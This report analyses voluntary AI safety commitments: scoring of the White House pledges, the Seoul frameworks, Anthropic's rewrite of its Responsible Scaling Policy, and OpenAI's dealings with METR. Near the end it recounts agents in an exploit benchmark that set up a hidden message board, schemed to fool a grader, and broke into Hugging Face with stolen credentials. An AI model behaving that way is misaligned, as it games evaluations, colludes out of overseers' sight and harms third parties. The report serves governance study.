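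The commitment on risks to society has the vaguest wording. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research", among other things, and an outsider cannot judge whether a company has empowered a team enough. The commitment on reporting flaws is more concrete. Companies promised "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay people for finding security flaws, and anyone can check this by reading a programme's rules.

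The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. Taken literally, it committed a company slightly behind the leader to almost nothing about its next model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so a drop in voluntary effort after that would not by itself have been a sign of crowding out. On the day of the announcement, PBS pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

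### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the commitments. It relied on evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

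Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and initially agreed on 76%. Random guessing would have led to agreement on about half. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording as a core reason for the disagreements. If two careful outsiders differ on a quarter of the cases, many of these promises are too ambiguous to count as formal clauses.

Some companies also interpreted their promises more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Officials could not tell whether Meta had misunderstood the commitment or was stretching it, which is the problem Gibbons and Henderson describe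 with unclear promises.

### Whether concrete wording helped

The table shows the average score for each commitment. The middle column is a rough classification based on whether most of a commitment names specific actions. Wang and colleagues did not classify the commitments this way.

| Commitment | Wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Concrete | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | Concrete | 64% |
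| Research risks to society | Vague | 55% |
| Share information about risks | Vague | 53% |
| Red-team new models | Concrete | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Vague | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Concrete | 34% |
| Protect model weights | Concrete | 23% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for model weights because it counts Palantir as 0%, while the detailed results give Palantir 100%. The score is the lowest of the eight either way.

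Companies did not clearly do better on concrete commitments than on vague ones. Without the commitment to mark AI-generated content, they earned 46% of the available points on concrete commitments and 49% on vague ones. The marking commitment is a special case because the researchers gave full marks to the half of companies that make no audio or visual models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84% on marking. Adding only those eight companies' marking scores raises the concrete score to 51%, still about the same as the vague one.

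A comparison within the commitment on public reporting is more informative. Companies promised to report both their models' capabilities and their safety evaluations, and outsiders can check the two promises about equally easily. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the capability reporting to market forces, since a company wants customers to know what its model can do. Commercial interests seem to have mattered more here than the precision of the promise.

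The scoring made vague commitments easier to meet. The researchers gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter standard would have lowered the scores for vague commitments, so the averages may understate how seriously the companies took the concrete ones.

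The companies also made their promises to the government and the public, and no company's promise depended on another's. In that respect, the pledges resemble the Zurich buyers' one-sided promises more than the handshakes in Kessler and Leider's study.

### What a low score can mean

A score of zero on an indicator means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything about their compliance. A company that protects its model weights well has a good reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could make the weights less secure, but each of the three indicators on model weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could have disclosed more.

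Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low score on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had little to offer a reward for, since the White House gave essentially the same list of commitments to every company, including some that largely do not develop models.

The scores could also be too high. The researchers used only what companies published about themselves, not leaks or news reports, so a company that described a safeguard but neglected it in practice would still have earned the point. An earlier review by *MIT Technology Review* had a similar weakness because it relied on the companies' own answers. Six of the first seven signatories replied, and according to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and marking AI-generated content but less on sharing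 information and public reporting.

Even perfect information about compliance would not show what the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before July 2023 or similar companies that never signed. A company that had always planned to red-team its models gets the same credit as one that started because of its promise. Scoring the same 30 indicators from documents published before July 2023 would give a partial answer. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest companies publish a report after six months, partly to clarify whether they acted differently because of the commitment.

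### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Repeated contact could explain this, as in the relational-contract model. The forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help members comply with voluntary commitments. The four founders scored between 73% and 83%, while the two later members each scored 67%. That fits the idea that longer contact helps, but six members are too few for a firm conclusion.

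Members also gained some points directly from membership, because two of the 30 indicators covered sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows only from 34 points to about 30.

Company size and resources do not explain the differences in scores well. Apple scored lowest, and IBM and Nvidia scored 53% and 50%, while Anthropic, then a much smaller company, scored 80%. Signing early did not guarantee a high score either. Inflection, the only first-round company that did not join the forum, scored 37%, below the 45% average for companies that signed in September.

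The most likely explanation is that companies already doing this kind of safety work were also the first to sign and join the forum. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the early signatories' existing practices probably fitted the commitments better. The forum began in the same month as the commitments, so it is very hard to separate their effects. Amazon and Meta joined the forum ten months later, in May 2024. A noticeable rise in their compliance after that would be some evidence that contact helped, but the study scored each company only once.

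Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed memoranda of understanding that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The original promise was to "work toward" sharing information, and it seems to have led to this kind of access only where the company and the government wrote down the terms. The memoranda were also evidence that the researchers could find, so other companies may have shared information without earning the point.

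The US government has since offered other developers a similar arrangement. Under an executive order of June 2026, a company can give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and states that companies do not need a licence to release a model. As with the binding price in the Zurich markets, the firm duties fall mainly on one side, in this case the government, so officials can learn something by seeing which developers take part.

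### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies reaffirmed most of the White House pledges as "current best practices". Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and this promise was much easier to check than the earlier pledges. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also required the companies to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

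The deadline seems to have had an effect. Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, listed new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. These companies might all have published eventually, but probably not at the same time without a deadline. The White House scores contain no comparable evidence that a pledge changed what companies did.

A civil-society tracker released after the deadline found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. xAI had produced only a draft. It also missed the new deadline of 10 May that it had set itself for the final version, according to Çelebi's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025).

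METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the latest count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, including ten of the original 16. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nothing for 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

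METR had already counted the same 12 companies in March 2025. The deadline apparently motivated companies that were willing to publish, but after it passed without consequences, none of the others published during the next nine months.

Companies were also better at publishing a framework than at including everything they had promised. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this if companies put their effort into whatever outsiders can most easily check. But thresholds are harder to write than a general policy, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

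Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report by an AI safety advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported from the same index that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, so a fuller framework can still promise less than the one it replaces.

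## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of the AI governance institute GovAI, that it was the first of its kind and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy was much more detailed than the White House commitments, but it gave no outsider the power to punish Anthropic for breaking it or to stop Anthropic from rewriting it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's most demanding promise.

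### If-then commitments and the implied pause

Anthropic built the policy around if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help people make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards much more capable models would need.

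Anthropic also planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. It expected some of the later safeguards to be too difficult for one company alone and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time those safeguards were needed.

If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

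The promise always had an escape clause, a term that lets a party relax its promise under stated conditions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the clause considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent, provided another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. But the clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause was unconditional.

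Anthropic loosened other precise terms. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several small lapses from the first year. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months.

In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, leaving out all sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main danger was that large numbers of users would get around the safeguards, and this danger did not depend on an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it started to apply.

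### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause, unless the escape clause applied | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
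| Security against theft by governments | Required for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of dated goals, which are not binding |
| Reports | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Less careful rivals | A reason to lower safeguards | The starting assumption |

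Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of its industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most capable models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading government could not steal a model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that stage is to do security research, monitor its AI development in detail, test its models' behaviour and publish reports.

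The new policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not assess its conclusions. Reviewers would see a nearly complete version and could publish anything except confidential information. These protections are useful, but people within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold.

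Three further promises depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- **If all its close rivals are safe.** If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make this argument, it will match their safety, and delay if necessary.
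- **If a rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the others are doing. In that situation, Anthropic had to be careful under the old policy but can carry on under the new one. If three evenly matched developers all adopted the new terms, each could wait for evidence about the other two, and none would have to strengthen its safeguards first. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the terms apply.

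Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest. None of the four revisions since February restored the promise to pause. One clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board, demand an outside review. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. It also allows Anthropic to show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance would have seen it.

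### How a precise promise helped

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, gives the most detailed account of how the old policy worked. He helped METR develop the idea behind such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began arguing for the rewrite a month later. He is an employee defending a change he led, though much of his account criticises a design he had helped to promote.

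Karnofsky's best example of a success is protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy.

The technical part was to build classifiers, separate AI filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy. But many other departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and ensure that companies offering Anthropic's models on their own platforms used the same filters. Many of these people had other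 priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public target that the leadership supported gave them a shared goal, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, kept track of decisions that might affect it.

The sales managers in Macaulay's study used promises to customers in much the same way. Public reporting had a similar effect. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to change one knew they would have to explain the change in the next report.

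None of this required a penalty. Karnofsky thinks the motivation came mostly from the prospect of embarrassment and of annoying the company's leaders. The example supports the view that a precise promise can increase cooperation even when it is unenforceable, much as handshakes did in Kessler and Leider's experiment.

It does not show how large the effect was. Anthropic notes in its announcement that some other companies have also introduced filters for biological weapons, so it might have built some anyway. Karnofsky is unsure whether the work deserved so much effort. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high.

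### How precise promises did harm

Karnofsky says the policy had mixed effects on Anthropic's security. It led the company to expand its security work, which he welcomes, but much of the effort went into preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its network. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they took attention from many smaller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against skilled employees with authorised access. He thinks such protection would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier standard, which did not require it, even without the data limits.

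Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift in attention. A similar problem arose with the three-month testing deadline, which Anthropic said in 2024 had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic said this before the argument over version 3.0, so it was not defending that rewrite, although it was justifying a looser deadline. Karnofsky also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He presents this as a general risk of strict policies, so the testing deadline is better evidence for it than his account.

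Karnofsky's most serious criticism concerns the higher safety levels. People inside Anthropic understood ASL-4 and above to require protection against theft by governments. The company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The goal was too distant to motivate people as ASL-3 had.

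It also put pressure on Anthropic's judgement, because the company's own policy would require a very costly pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Anthropic's public statements from the time are consistent with this. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do so, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one. A sceptic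 could reasonably suspect that Anthropic removed the threshold because a model was about to reach it. In its favour, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which the policy did not require, although Anthropic had separately promised such reports a few months earlier.

Part of the problem was that Anthropic judged its own models and stood to lose from an unwelcome result. It could have kept the pause and let an outside evaluator decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's reasons for moving slowly on outside review help explain why it did not. Anthropic has almost no experience of such reviews, and it has little recourse if a reviewer with access to secret information criticises it unfairly. Impartial reviewers may also be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors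 to the organisations that might review it. These difficulties are real, but they also apply to the new risk reports.

### The argument over trust

Critics of version 3.0 objected to the loss of the pause commitment and to how Anthropic had presented it. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood the commitment as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. Some of those people now have less confidence in Anthropic's other commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression.

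In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He had some sympathy with the view that nobody can identify every red line in advance, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic could not identify any. He also objected to the requirement for a strong argument that a model is safe, because Anthropic's staff "decide what is a good argument". In this report's terms, that requirement is hardly a formal clause, because outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether Anthropic has met it.

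Karnofsky replies that changing the policy took a year of hard work, so Anthropic could never casually discard it. He thinks that waiting until a model had crossed a threshold would have looked worse, because other companies would have learned that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He also doubts that the old promise restrained anyone, because a company that did not care about safety would have abandoned it at the decisive moment, and one that did care needed freedom to choose the most useful safeguards.

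The two sides also disagree about what a pause by one company would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. They don't think a company would have the same effect by admitting high risk in a report while still defending the release of its model. Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show its models are safe but cannot convince others they are dangerous. He thinks a pause in that period might make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors. He accepts that a pause could be right in some circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could write a good definition of them in advance.

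Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also value the roadmap and the risk reports, particularly because the reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. The AI Safety Index found that the largest developers weakened some of their safety commitments later in 2026, though competition could explain that without any influence from Anthropic.

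They also identify promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. This weakens the argument that flexibility was unavoidable, because competition may make a long pause too expensive but does not prevent the board from voting on a release.

### Whether Anthropic has kept the new commitments

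Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of past goals, so outsiders can compare each goal with the result.

| Goal | First target date | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Review how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; set no further goal |
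| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled by 8 July |
| Build a tool to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built a working prototype |
| Check systematically that models follow Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
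| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug-hunters can | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a fairly good record, especially for goals that Anthropic was free to ignore. The jailbreak goal also had a clear test. Anthropic ran an automated system against three generations of its biological-weapons filters, using eight questions it had set for outside participants. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter and question, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the participants had needed weeks or months.

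Anthropic postponed the secure research environment to work on a long list of ordinary security improvements. This fits Karnofsky's case for flexibility, because he thought the old policy had neglected that kind of work.

The goal on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, is more worrying. Anthropic admits that it tested its arguments about the models' behaviour less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That could be sensible, but a check for rare and serious problems will usually find nothing. The current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists dated goals for security, preventing misuse and public policy, but none for alignment (making models behave as intended) while the company reconsiders which goals would be useful.

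Anthropic has also published its risk reports on schedule so far. The first came out with version 3.0 in February, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. The second lists ways its analysis of misaligned models could be wrong, including that models may be more able to act covertly than Anthropic believes.

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research and had access to the complete text, although the policy did not yet require an outside review. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the disagreement that followed. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public version understated it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking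 that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, but METR considered it plausible that it had. Readers who saw only the public report could not have known how close the result was to the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. The roadmap had described this as plausible only from early 2027. Anthropic's response was supposed to include comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, which it had until January to finish setting up. Zinner found the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, but not in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

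The announcement supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic would assess risks more candidly if an unwelcome conclusion did not force it to pause. But it is only one case, and a company selling shares has other reasons to disclose a major risk.

It also exposed an ambiguity in the promise of outside review. The policy's overview suggests Anthropic will have its risk reports reviewed once the company meets the threshold, but the detailed rules require a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not crossed it, though the company is uncertain. On a strict reading, Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company without having to commission a review.

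### Crowding out or competition

Anthropic voluntarily paused releases in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay that the company might extend in January. The pause would have been unlikely if the old policy had destroyed Anthropic's willingness to do more than it had promised. But delaying a release for six weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than halting training, perhaps for years. Anthropic also faced different risks by then, so the delay does not show that removing the promise made the company more careful.

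Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI development needs to slow down but that stopping or pausing it would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also says that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit. Many recruits choose the company because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. If this is right, disappointed employees and recruits can punish a broken promise even though they cannot enforce it. That may be a strong reason to keep promises that demand little, but it was evidently not enough to make Anthropic retain its promise to pause.

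The changes look more like a result of competition than of crowding out. Anthropic gave up its most demanding promises and kept or added less demanding ones, such as publishing reports and protecting staff who report violations. Crowding out should have weakened the less demanding promises as well. The goal on Claude's constitution is a possible exception, but Anthropic retired it months after the rewrite, and the roadmap goals had never been binding.

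The policy attributes its rewrite to a collective action problem, in which a careful company that stops will only fall behind careless ones. Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the design, especially goals that Anthropic could not reach. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

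These explanations overlap. Anthropic could not reach the higher security levels within about two years while continuing to develop models at full speed. Without competitors, it could have taken more time. Competition was therefore probably the main reason the goals were unachievable, but not the only one. Anthropic's announcement cites a RAND report's conclusion that the strictest security standard is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies, help that a pause alone would not provide.

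Unclear thresholds were a separate problem. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests could not show whether the models would help someone make a weapon. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. With clearer evidence, governments might have been persuaded to impose the same safeguards on every developer, which would have made the promise to pause much less of a burden for Anthropic.

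Crowding out therefore plays a smaller role. The narrow focus on model theft shifted effort from one kind of security work to another without reducing anyone's willingness to work on safety. The pressure on risk assessments is closer to crowding out, because candour is voluntary and the old policy discouraged it. But Karnofsky reports only the pressure, and no public evidence shows that it made Anthropic's assessments less honest.

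## OpenAI, METR and the terms of outside evaluation

Anthropic judged its own models, so outsiders mostly had to trust its results. An outside evaluator can check such results, but it learns far more if the company's staff talk to it freely. In summer 2026, OpenAI let METR investigate a serious incident before OpenAI had settled its rules for evaluators who work on its premises. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. In November, OpenAI signed agreements that limit whom evaluators can talk to and what they can publish.

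### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

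OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one agent found that it could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool the grader instead. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They used stolen credentials and a malicious dataset to get into its servers and reached private records before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

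OpenAI had some warning before the main message board appeared on 8 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June and were already leaving messages there. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved new experiments on 7 July.

### What METR could see and publish

METR sent two of its staff and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for every agent that had used the message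 board. OpenAI also let the team's AI tools process up to 400 million tokens a minute, instead of 40 million. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth.

OpenAI responded to METR's criticism by sharing more than it had first offered, which looks like informal trust working well. But OpenAI had also agreed in writing at the outset that METR could publish the scope and terms of its work. That agreement may have encouraged some of the openness, since any refusal might have become public.

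METR checked whether its transcripts were complete rather than relying only on goodwill. It picked 100 messages at random, traced them to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. It could not fully check the message board itself, because agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages but cannot rule it out.

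OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes were also out of scope, so METR did not assess the decision to restart the experiments. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain why the agents took orders from each other, but METR could not pursue it because it was also out of scope.

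This investigation was preliminary by METR's standard. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full one, which could take weeks or months, should examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any request from METR or Redwood.

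OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the description of scope and terms. METR's private report to the company had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except for the cuts METR marks in the text.

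These terms were still an improvement on those from two months earlier. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later took part in the attack, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it. The later terms let OpenAI remove only non-public facts, which gave it less power to shape the evaluator's criticism.

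METR took no payment for the August investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It needed the models because there were too many long transcripts for people to read in the time available. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the analysis, and METR admits it might not have noticed if they had lied.

The more serious threat to METR's independence was its need for future access. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Both sides have something to lose in a relational contract, which gave OpenAI a reason to be open but also gave METR a reason to be gentle in its criticism.

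### Three dismissals

By early October, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

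Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three said their work with outside safety organisations was within their roles.

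EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from later in October that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

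OpenAI has not publicly described the conduct or the information at issue, so outsiders do not know whether the researchers revealed anything that METR was not entitled to see, which rule each broke, or whether managers had tolerated the chats. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that the case shows AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

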